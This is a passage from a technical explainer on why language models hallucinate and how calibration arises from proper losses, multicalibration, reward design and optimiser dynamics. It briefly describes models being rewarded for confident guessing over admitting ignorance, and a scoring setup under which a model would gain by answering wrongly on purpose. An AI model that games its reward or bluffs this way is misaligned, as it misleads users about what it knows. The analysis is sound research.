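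In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called answers of this kind imitative falsehoods, meaning false statements that have high probability on the training distribution. They wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model they tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, avoided false statements on 58 percent of the questions. A person with internet access did so on 94 percent of a sample of 250.

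Within most model families, the largest models were the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative. The largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. One would expect this trend if larger models fit the training distribution better and that distribution contains such falsehoods.

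The trend could have other explanations. The scoring counted "No comment" as truthful, so small models could score well by saying little. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where saying little was not an option. Lin and colleagues also discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which could have biased the comparison against it. However, the trend also appeared in other model families, and larger models did better on control questions with the same sentence structure but no misconception.

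Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that further training after the text-prediction stage reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Invented details are harder to remove. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reports a February 2026 test of four leading models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions about obscure facts.

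| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point or two. The models ran on default settings, so the table doesn't reliably show which is best. Few people have any belief about most of these facts, so the wrong answers are unlikely to be popular misconceptions.

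### Why a base model invents facts

Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model, trained only to predict text, will produce plausible falsehoods (hallucinations) even if its training text contains no errors. In their proof, they compare generating text with the easier task of classifying a given text as valid or not.

Divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. The classifier's test is half real text, all of it valid, and half errors drawn uniformly from *E*. Any language model can take this test: it labels a text valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Write err for the probability that the model generates an error and err<sub>class</sub> for the share of the test that it gets wrong. Then

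$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here δ is the difference between how often real text and generated text lie above the threshold.

One of the two ways the model can fail the test is by rating an error above the threshold. The model then generates that error with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, but the error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. Such errors therefore count at least twice as much in generation as in classification.

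The model may also give valid text a probability below the threshold. If a share *B* of real text falls there, that text makes up *B*/2 of the test. If δ is small, about a share *B* of the model's own output also falls below the threshold. Each valid text there has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so together they make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the output. The rest of the output below the threshold must be errors.

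For a single unknown birthday, the bound is very close to the actual error rate. There are 365 possible dates, and a model with no information gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid. It misclassifies only the true date, which makes up half the test. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.725 percent, and the model's actual error rate when generating a date is 364/365, or 99.726 percent.

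The argument needs δ to be small, and cross-entropy training tends to make it so. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the size of the slope of the loss with respect to a single factor that scales all the above-threshold probabilities. If δ is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to perform it has not yet minimized the loss. In the terms of the previous section, the auditor function picks out the texts to which the model assigns probabilities above the threshold.

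### The birthday case

Many facts follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. For these, Kalai and colleagues link the error rate to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthday questions wrong.

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many items in a sample appear only once, the next draw will often be new. The share of items that appear only once therefore estimates the probability that the next birthday question is about someone whose birthday is not in the training text. Einstein's birthday appears many times, but an ordinary person's may appear only once, in an obituary.

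With *N* training examples, a share *s* of one-off facts, and 364 wrong dates for each person, the theorem guarantees with at least 99 percent probability that

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

The third term can be large. For *s* = 0.2 and δ = 0, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least only about 8 percent with a million examples, and 18 percent with a hundred million. The "20 percent" figure therefore applies only to very large collections of facts. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that is calibrated in the required sense and has an error rate of at most about *s*, so the bound can't be much higher in this setting.

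The simplified setting assumes that each correct answer is random and independent of the others, that there is only one way to write it, and that users' questions cover people in the same proportions as the training text. Kalai and colleagues call the last assumption unrealistic, but they expect more errors when it does not hold or when the training text contains mistakes.

The theorem already allows the training text to contain passages in which people admit ignorance, so such passages don't solve the problem. A calibrated base model answers as often as the training text does, even for people whose birthdays the text omits. If it always replied "I don't know" for those people, its output would no longer match the training distribution, and δ would be large.

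Language models also invent answers about facts that are not rare. They have often made up references, for example, although titles of publications usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the models represent such facts badly, which is approximation error in the terms used earlier. Their simplest example is a model that predicts each word from the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability after each. It is wrong at least half the time over the two sentences, whatever its training data.

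### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could correctly answer the questions it covers and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would predict text very poorly.

In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue that no model can avoid errors. They list all computable models and all inputs, and define the "true" answer for each input *i* to differ from model *i*'s output, so every model is wrong at least once. They also use the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm solves it for every program, so any model that always answers yes or no will be wrong on infinitely many programs.

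The two positions differ mainly over what counts as a hallucination. For Kalai and colleagues, "I don't know" is a valid reply. In the halting proof, it isn't a permitted output, and in the proof by listing, any reply that differs from the constructed truth is a failure, even "I don't know". Mohsin and colleagues therefore show that no model can answer everything correctly, which doesn't rule out a model that makes no false claims.

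A more practical objection is that the theorems do not measure anything. Vempala, a co-author, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The 2026 version cites later experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the relation between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

### Why guessing pays

If only base models must hallucinate, later training could remove the problem. Kalai and colleagues attribute its persistence largely to how developers grade their models. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of guessing a birthday correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. Under this grading, guessing never scores lower on average than saying "I don't know", however unlikely the guess is to be right.

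Now subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with *t* between 0 and 1. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when *p* > *t*. A penalty of 1 point makes answering worthwhile above 50 percent confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75 percent, and a penalty of 9 above 90 percent. The 10 percent guess loses 0.8 points on average even under the mildest of these.

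Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance could still score lower than an answer with factual errors. Such grading is a misspecified signal for developers who want reliable models.

The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two models, as it does for OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 20.6 percent of the questions correctly and 76.8 percent wrongly. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Counting only correct answers puts o4-mini ahead, but subtracting a point for each wrong answer puts it more than 50 points behind. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, with 21.8 percent correct to o4-mini's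 20.2 percent.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to print the scoring rule in each question and to do so in the main benchmarks, not just in special tests for hallucination. They tried this on the four models in the table above, together with a simple filter: the model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. Without a stated rule, the filter cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71 to 61 percent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the rule in the prompt, the filter improved the score of every model at every penalty they tried, including zero. (At zero penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.)

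But stating the rule did not stop the guessing. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the filter, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident an answer should be. Their experiment changed prompts and added a filter but did not retrain any model, so it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from benchmark grading.

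### Adding a proper score to the reward

Damani and colleagues changed the training reward itself. Many models that reason step by step learn by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more probable. The usual reward is 1 if the final answer matches the recorded one and 0 otherwise, so it has the same weakness as right-or-wrong grading. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence *q* after its answer, and subtracted the Brier score:

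$$R = a - (q - a)^2,$$

where *a* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

For an answer with probability *p* of being correct, the best confidence to report is *q* = *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the most probable answer is also the best one to give. A model that gives a certainly wrong answer and reports zero confidence receives a reward of 0.

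Not every proper score has this property. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an answer that is 50 percent likely to be correct, given with 50 percent confidence, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence has a reward of 0. The model would therefore get a higher expected reward by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer was less than about 65 percent likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded proper scores avoid this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

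They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They then measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
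|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward lowered the calibration error on HotpotQA, but only because accuracy rose. The trained model had an error of 0.37 at 63 percent accuracy, which is what a model would get by claiming certainty every time. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. With the Brier score, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by about one point, and the model's confidence became almost perfectly calibrated. On unfamiliar datasets, its confidence was still off by 21 points on average.

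On mathematics problems, the Brier reward reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. A variant first trained to imitate written examples of reasoning about uncertainty was even better calibrated, but its accuracy on other kinds of questions fell significantly.

The confidence score a model writes down may not reflect how uncertain its answers are. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that a Llama model trained by this method could give quite different confidence scores to responses with the same answer. They propose measuring confidence by sampling several answers and checking how many agree in meaning. Their training reward favours correct answers that agree with the other samples and wrong answers that don't.

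Yu and colleagues compared the two methods on models from three families. Averaged over four question sets, the calibration error with their method was 0.108 for Llama, 0.111 for Qwen and 0.130 for Mistral, compared with 0.163, 0.199 and 0.184 with the Brier reward. On HotpotQA, Llama was less accurate with their method (27 percent) than with the right-or-wrong reward (31 percent).

Unlike the Brier reward, the reward used by Yu and colleagues has not been proven to produce calibration. Its agreement term for each answer is one minus the absolute difference between the rate of agreement and correctness, the same form as the improper score described above. If training could set the rate of agreement freely, the best choice would be full agreement on any answer more than 50 percent likely to be right and none on the others. The calibration they measured is therefore an experimental result that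 may not hold for other models or datasets.

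## When no detectable systematic error is left

A model trained with a proper loss rarely reaches the true probabilities. Whether its remaining errors are systematic depends on which patterns one tests for, so an exact definition of "no systematic error" has to specify the tests.

### Auditor functions

Suppose the delivery company now predicts the probability *f*(*x*) that a parcel will be late. The outcome *y* is 1 if it is late and 0 if it isn't. An auditor function *c* takes the inputs and the prediction, and returns a weight between −1 and 1. It could be 1 on rainy days and 0 on dry ones, or 1 when the prediction is above 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The predictor is multicalibrated for a class of auditor functions, with tolerance γ, if

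$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[c(x, f(x))\,(y - f(x))\right]\right| \leq \gamma \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in the class.}$$

This condition resembles the one at which gradient descent stops, but it covers every function in the class, including those that no parameter of the model can produce.

Suppose the predictor has one term for long routes and one for rain, as in the earlier table of delivery times, and all four kinds of delivery are equally common.

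| Route and weather | True probability of delay | Prediction | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, dry | 0.20 | 0.15 | +0.05 |
| Short, rainy | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| Long, dry | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Long, rainy | 0.70 | 0.65 | +0.05 |

If an auditor function picks out only rainy days, or only long routes, the residuals it selects average zero. If the function is instead +1 in the first and last rows and −1 in the middle two, its product with the residual averages 0.05. Adding 0.05 times this function to the predictions makes all four exactly right.

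The correction is not always complete, but it always helps. For any auditor function *c*, let β be the average of *c* times the residual, and let *L* be the expected squared loss. Then

$$\begin{aligned} L(f + \beta c) &= \mathbb{E}\left[(y - f - \beta c)^2\right] \\ &= L(f) - 2\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[c\,(y - f)\right] + \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[c^2\right] \\ &\leq L(f) - \beta^2, \end{aligned}$$

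because the average in the middle term is β itself and *c*² is at most 1. If a corrected prediction lies below 0 or above 1, moving it to the nearest limit can only reduce the loss further. In the table, the loss falls from 0.2075 to 0.205, which is exactly β².

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration to protect against discrimination, and showed how to learn a multicalibrated predictor from labelled examples. The algorithm repeatedly looks for a violation and adds a correction. Correcting a violation larger than γ lowers the loss by more than γ². The loss is at most 1 at the start, so the algorithm can make at most 1/γ² such corrections.

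The guarantee is weak for small groups. If a group makes up a share *s* of all cases, its average residual can be as large as γ/*s*. With a tolerance of γ = 0.01, the average residual is at most 2 percentage points for a group containing half of all parcels, but it could be as large as 50 points for a group containing 2 percent of them.

The choice of class matters even more. If the class contained every possible function, one of them would be the true probability minus the prediction. The average product for that function is the mean squared systematic error, so only a predictor with the true probabilities would pass at zero tolerance. Classes at the other extreme contain only functions of the prediction, and they test for ordinary calibration.

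### The post-processing gap

A model is calibrated if, for example, 40 percent of the parcels with a predicted delay probability of 0.4 are late. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, worked out when minimising a proper loss leads to this. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error, which is the largest value of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\eta(f(x))\,(y - f(x))\right]$$

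over all functions η that stay between −1 and 1 and have no slope steeper than 1.

The limit on the slope prevents tiny changes in the predictions from causing large changes in the score. Suppose half of all parcels are late and the model predicts 0.5 for every one, which is perfectly calibrated. If the predictions change to 0.501 for the parcels that will be late and 0.499 for the rest, a measure that treats each predicted value separately jumps to almost 0.5, because every parcel at 0.501 is late and every parcel at 0.499 is on time. The smooth calibration error rises only to about 0.0005.

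The post-processing gap is the amount by which the expected squared loss would fall if someone replaced every prediction *v* by *v* + η(*v*), using the best η with the same limit on its slope. Błasiok and colleagues prove that

$$(\text{smooth calibration error})^2 \;\leq\; \text{post-processing gap} \;\leq\; 2 \times \text{smooth calibration error}.$$

The left inequality follows from the three-line argument above, with η(*f*(*x*)) as the auditor function. For the right inequality, the same expansion shows that adding η lowers the loss by twice the average of η times the residual, minus the average of η². The first term is at most twice the smooth calibration error, and subtracting the second can only reduce the gain. For example, if no such adjustment can lower the loss by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. Similar bounds hold for cross-entropy when the adjustment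 applies to the logits.

A model can therefore be calibrated while its loss is far above the minimum. In the table of routes, 40 percent of parcels are late overall, so a model that predicts 0.4 for every parcel is perfectly calibrated, with a squared loss of 0.24. The model in the table is slightly miscalibrated, since 70 percent of the parcels for which it predicts 0.65 are late, but its loss is only 0.2075 and its predictions are much more useful.

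### Where logistic regression fails

Logistic regression does not always give well-calibrated predictions, even though it optimises a proper loss directly. Błasiok and colleagues show this with a counterexample to the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular programming library, which states that the predictions are well calibrated by default because the method optimises such a loss. The example has a single input, *x*. Half of all cases have outcome 0, with *x* spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half have outcome 1, with *x* spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of outcome 1 is therefore 0 when *x* is below −1, one half when *x* is between −1 and 1, and 1 when *x* is above 1.

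Logistic regression can only produce an S-shaped curve, because its logit has to be a straight line in *x*. Solving the stationarity condition numerically for this example gives a logit of about 1.45*x*.

| *x* | True probability | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 |

Only half of the cases with a prediction of 0.79 have outcome 1. Gradient descent will not fix this, because the average residual is already zero and the residuals are uncorrelated with *x*. The loss would fall if predictions between 0.19 and 0.81 moved towards one half and the rest moved towards 0 or 1, but no choice of slope and intercept does this.

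A model that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated here. Its cross-entropy is 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the fitted curve and 0.35 for the true probabilities, so minimising the loss leads away from it.

### Building the correction into a larger network

A neural network with a few more units can incorporate a correction of this kind. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) formalize this in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* as a theorem about networks of *n* units and auditor functions that a network of *k* units can compute.

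Suppose a network *f* of *n* units fails the test for some auditor function *c*. The corrected predictor *f* + β*c* is itself a network. It needs *n* units to compute *f*, *k* to compute *c*, and two more to keep the result between 0 and 1. Write OPT<sub>n</sub> for the lowest expected loss that any network of *n* units can reach, and suppose the loss of *f* is within ε of it. Since the correction lowers the loss by at least β²,

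$$\beta^2 \;\leq\; L(f) - \text{OPT}_{n+k+2} \;\leq\; \varepsilon + \left(\text{OPT}_n - \text{OPT}_{n+k+2}\right).$$

If *k* + 2 extra units can lower the best loss by at most α, then the violation β is at most √(α + ε) for every auditor function in the class. A larger violation would mean that adding those units could lower the best loss by more than α, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem has to exclude network sizes at which a few more units would greatly reduce the loss, but there cannot be many of them. The best loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as networks grow. If size increases in steps of *k* + 2 units, the best loss can fall by more than α at most 1/α times. Such a sequence of steps can begin at *k* + 2 different sizes, so at most (*k* + 2)/α sizes are exceptions. For auditor networks of 100 units and a tolerance of 0.01, with the loss fully minimised, there are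 at most about a million exceptions, or 1 percent of all sizes up to a hundred million units.

Błasiok and colleagues cannot show that this count is the best possible for neural networks. For a simpler family, functions that depend on only a few of their inputs, they prove that about as many exceptions occur. They also show that adding a small penalty for size to the loss avoids all exceptions.

Unlike most earlier results of this kind, this theorem does not assume that the model can represent the true probabilities, so a network may have a large approximation error and still pass every test in the class. But the theorem applies to the best network of a given size, not necessarily to the one that stochastic gradient descent finds. Błasiok and colleagues call their setting highly unrealistic because it assumes unlimited data and computing power. They also warn against concluding that optimising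 a network makes it fair. A group that the inputs do not identify gets no protection, and the researchers knew of no experiment that had measured multicalibration in large networks.

### Training loss and test loss

Image classifiers from the 2010s seem to contradict the argument. They were trained with cross-entropy, yet Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that they were poorly calibrated, and some were severely overconfident. Much smaller networks from an earlier period had been well calibrated.

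The theorems apply to the expected loss on new cases, whereas these classifiers minimised the loss on a small training set until they fitted it almost perfectly. A two-category classifier might give every answer a probability of 0.999, and be right on all its training images but only 80 percent of new ones. Its training loss is 0.001, and lowering its confidence to 0.8 would raise that to 0.22. On new images, the same change would lower the loss from 1.38 to 0.50. The post-processing gap is therefore zero on the training set but large on new data, and only the gap on new data determines calibration there.

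Błasiok and colleagues use this distinction to explain why newer models are better calibrated, since the two losses are almost the same when the dataset is massive. They offer several reasons why developers might end up with a small gap on new data. One is that developers would already have added another layer if doing so clearly lowered the test loss. Another, which they call speculative, is that gradient descent finds simple improvements by itself.

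Futami and Nitanda (2025) prove part of this in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*. They show that the smooth calibration error on new cases is at most the training error plus a term for the difference between the two. They also derive conditions under which gradient boosting, two-layer networks and some other methods achieve both good accuracy and good calibration. These results don't cover deep networks. Developers can still correct a model after training if it fails in practice. According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), current multicalibration algorithms all do this, using extra validation data that the original model was not trained on.

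### Grouping a language model's answers by meaning

Language models read most of their training text about once, so their training loss is close to their loss on new text. Their next-token probabilities should therefore be well calibrated, and for base models they typically are. But a user cares about the answer, which can be worded in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, and the next-token loss has no term for meaning.

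Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether calibration extends to meanings in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They asked a model each question 50 times, with five worked examples in the prompt, and grouped the responses by meaning. Another language model grouped most of the non-mathematical answers. The model's confidence is the share of responses in the largest group, and the model counts as correct if that group matches the reference answer. If 35 of 50 responses mean Paris, the confidence is 70 percent, and a calibrated model should be right on about 70 percent of the questions where it has that confidence.

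They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual ones (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics, after writing out their reasoning (chain of thought).

| Model and style of answer | Typical result |
|---|---|
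| Base model, direct answer | Well calibrated, in nearly all cases |
| Base model, chain of thought | Underconfident on mathematics |
| Instruction-trained model, direct answer | Often overconfident |
| Instruction-trained model, chain of thought | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Base models that answered directly were well calibrated regardless of size, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. The underconfidence with chain of thought comes partly from how the test works. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the 50 responses.

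The instruction-trained models differ from base models in many ways, so Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three models from one line of development: the base model Mistral-7B, a version fine-tuned on example answers with cross-entropy, and that fine-tuned version after further training with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one, and does not use a proper loss. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This suggests that the preference stage caused the miscalibration, although the comparison covers only one family of models.

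### Why calibration might extend to meanings

Suppose a model is 70 percent confident on a set of questions but right on only 60 percent of them. Reducing the probability of every response in its largest group until the group's total falls from 0.7 to 0.6 would lower the cross-entropy by about 0.02 per question. If training has left no change of this kind that would lower the cross-entropy, the model must be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues divide this argument into three steps and have fully proved only one.

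A model is perfectly calibrated on its answer groups exactly when no reweighting by any function of its confidence can lower the loss. This theorem extends the link between calibration and post-processing from single predictions to whole responses.

They then assume that a trained base model has no improvements left that it could easily learn. The composition theorem supports this indirectly by showing that, for most network sizes, adding a small network to the best network of that size can't improve it much. But the theorem doesn't cover actual training runs.

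The remaining step is to work out which reweightings are easy to learn. A language model produces one token at a time, so to make Paris-type answers less likely it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token onwards. To do this, it must estimate how often its response will end up meaning Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small added circuit can perform the reweighting if it receives such estimates as each token is written, and they conjecture that the reweighting is then also easy to learn. This would explain the results for chain of thought, because a model usually can't predict the final answer to a hard problem before it has worked through the steps.

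They tested the conjecture with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. Without using the correct answers, they trained these weights on GSM8K questions to give the original model's distribution of final answers immediately, with no reasoning. They did this for five Qwen2.5 base models and three styles of answer, then compared how well the added weights predicted the distribution on unseen questions with the original model's calibration error. When the predictions were good, the original model was also well calibrated. The predictions were bad only in the chain-of-thought cases and when the smallest model answered in sentences. This agrees with the conjecture, but it is a correlation over 15 cases from one dataset, and chain of thought could harm calibration for some other reason.

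Unlike the image classifiers, the base models showed no large differences in calibration when they answered directly. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to how developers decide when to stop training. Language model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, while classifier developers watch the share of wrong answers and often continue as the held-out loss gets worse.

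### Limits of the result for base models

The argument applies only to questions similar to the training data. For example, Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect calibration on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions. A good average over a dataset can also hide differences between phrasings. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that models may give very different distributions of answers to two questions with the same meaning. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) treats it as an open question whether calibration by meaning extends from short answers to long scientific ones, whose steps depend on each other.

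Base models develop a systematic error when they write long texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's average loss on human text with its entropy, which is its average loss on text it generated itself. In a calibrated model, the two are equal. In base models, the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy rose. Errors accumulate because the model always continues human text during training, but has to continue its own text when it generates, including any odd words it has produced.

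On ordinary text, the mismatch hardly shrank as models got larger. Cao and colleagues calculate that, at close to the rate of improvement they measured, cutting it to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. On computer code, the mismatch shrank faster. In principle, a single rescaling of the probabilities of whole texts could remove the mismatch without raising the loss, but computing it would require a sum over every possible text. This fits the view that training removes a systematic error only if the correction is easy for the model to learn.

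### Calibrated but wrong

A perfectly calibrated model can still get most of its answers wrong. If a base model is 30 percent confident in its answers to a set of obscure questions and gets 30 percent of them right, it is calibrated on those questions. The uninformed model in the birthday example is also calibrated, although it is almost always wrong. Among the base models that answered directly, Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error.

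## Errors that training corrects slowly or never sees

Training can leave errors in place even when the labels are correct and the loss is sound. Some errors shrink so slowly that training ends before they are gone. Others never show up in the training data, so they produce no error signal. A step that corrects one kind of case can also change the model's behaviour on very different ones.

### Smooth patterns first

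In the delivery model, the error modes with the largest eigenvalues disappeared first. In neural networks, these modes are usually the smooth patterns. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce the sum of ten sine waves, which ranged from 5 to 50 cycles across the input range. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as large as the slowest, so that most of the loss came from the fast waves.

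Gradient descent learns fast waves slowly partly because they need steep slopes, which require large weights, and it builds up large weights only gradually. Fast waves also depend on precise combinations of many parameters. When Rahaman and colleagues added small random changes to a trained network's parameters, the fast waves were disrupted most.

Learning coarse patterns before fine detail helps if the fine detail is noise. In a test on handwritten digits, Rahaman and colleagues added fine-grained noise to the correct answers. The network came closest to the true answers after about 200 steps, then got worse as it fitted the noise.

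Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, showed that when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, very wide networks learn smoother functions first because those functions have larger kernel eigenvalues. Fridovich-Keil (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found the same preference in modern image classifiers, but changes that improved test accuracy tended to make the learned function vary faster overall and more slowly close to the examples of each class.

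Some patterns have no smooth part to learn first. Suppose each input has twenty bits, and the answer is 1 when an odd number of three particular bits are 1. Each of the three bits is uncorrelated with the answer, and so is each pair, so a model that has found only one or two of them predicts no better than chance. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, networks learned such rules only after a long plateau in the loss, followed by a sudden drop. The network makes gradual progress during the plateau that the loss curve does not show. The paper also cites a study which found that transformers, the networks behind most language models, prefer simple functions so strongly that researchers can build noisy datasets of this kind from which transformers never learn the rule.

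### Rare cases

Suppose one delivery in a thousand passes through customs, and the model has one parameter for these deliveries and another for all the rest. The average gradient weights each residual by how often it occurs, so after *t* steps the error on a kind of delivery with share π is

$$e(t) = (1 - \eta\pi)^t \, e(0).$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, the error on ordinary deliveries halves in about 7 steps, and the error on customs deliveries halves in about 6,900. A higher learning rate corrects the customs error faster, but above about 2 the ordinary parameter diverges, and even at that limit the customs error takes about 350 steps to halve.

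The calculation assumes that predictions for the two kinds of delivery share no parameters. If they share some, training on ordinary deliveries also changes the customs predictions and can make them more or less accurate.

Under cross-entropy, the last part of the error disappears even more slowly. Once the correct answer has most of the probability, the residual is about equal to the loss ℓ. The lead of the correct logit then grows at a rate of about πℓ. Since ℓ falls exponentially with that lead,

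$$\frac{d\ell}{dt} \approx -\pi \ell^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ell(t) \approx \frac{1}{\pi t}.$$

In a simplified problem where each class has a single input of its own, training takes about 1,000 units of time to reach a loss of 0.01 on a class that makes up a tenth of the data, and about 100,000 on one that makes up a thousandth. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) proves the rate behind these figures.

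When one of two categories contains only 1 percent of cases, slow progress on it hardly affects the average loss. Slow progress on rare words affects the average more, because most words are rare and together they make up a large part of any text. Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model and divided its training tokens into ten groups of equal size, from the most common to the rarest. Stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups.

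They reproduced the problem with images. They started with the ten classes of handwritten digits, which have about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes with five images each, made by copying digits and adding a barcode in the corner. Half the data now belonged to classes a thousand times rarer than the rest, and gradient descent made almost no progress on that half. They computed the gradient from the whole dataset at every step, so the cause could not be random batches that missed the rare classes.

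Gradient descent does not always learn rare classes slowly. Kunstner and colleagues also constructed data in which each example had almost nothing in common with any other, and on that data gradient descent learned rare and common classes equally fast. The speed depends on how many examples push the same parameters in the same direction.

### How Adam changes the speeds

Adam, for years the standard optimiser for language models, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient *g* and one of its square:

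$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\, g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\, g^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}.$$

The β's set how quickly old gradients fade from each average, and ε prevents division by zero. If the gradient for the customs parameter is always a thousand times smaller than the gradient for the other parameter, *m* and √*v* are both a thousand times smaller too, so the factor cancels in the ratio *m*/√*v*. The ratio is roughly the sign of the gradient, so both parameters move at the same speed.

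The cancellation is only partial in small batches. If customs deliveries appear in one batch out of a thousand, *m* averages a thousandth of its usual size, but √*v* averages about a thirtieth. The customs parameter therefore moves about 3 percent as fast as a common one. That is still about thirty times its relative speed under plain gradient descent.

In both experiments above, Adam made progress on the rare groups as well as the common ones. Kunstner and colleagues then tested which part of Adam was responsible. A method that uses only the sign of each gradient did about as well on rare classes, while rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length helped much less. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped plain gradient descent, although this changes the objective. Sign-based steps don't shrink as the error shrinks, so the parameters oscillate around the solution unless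 the learning rate falls.

### Muon and rare facts

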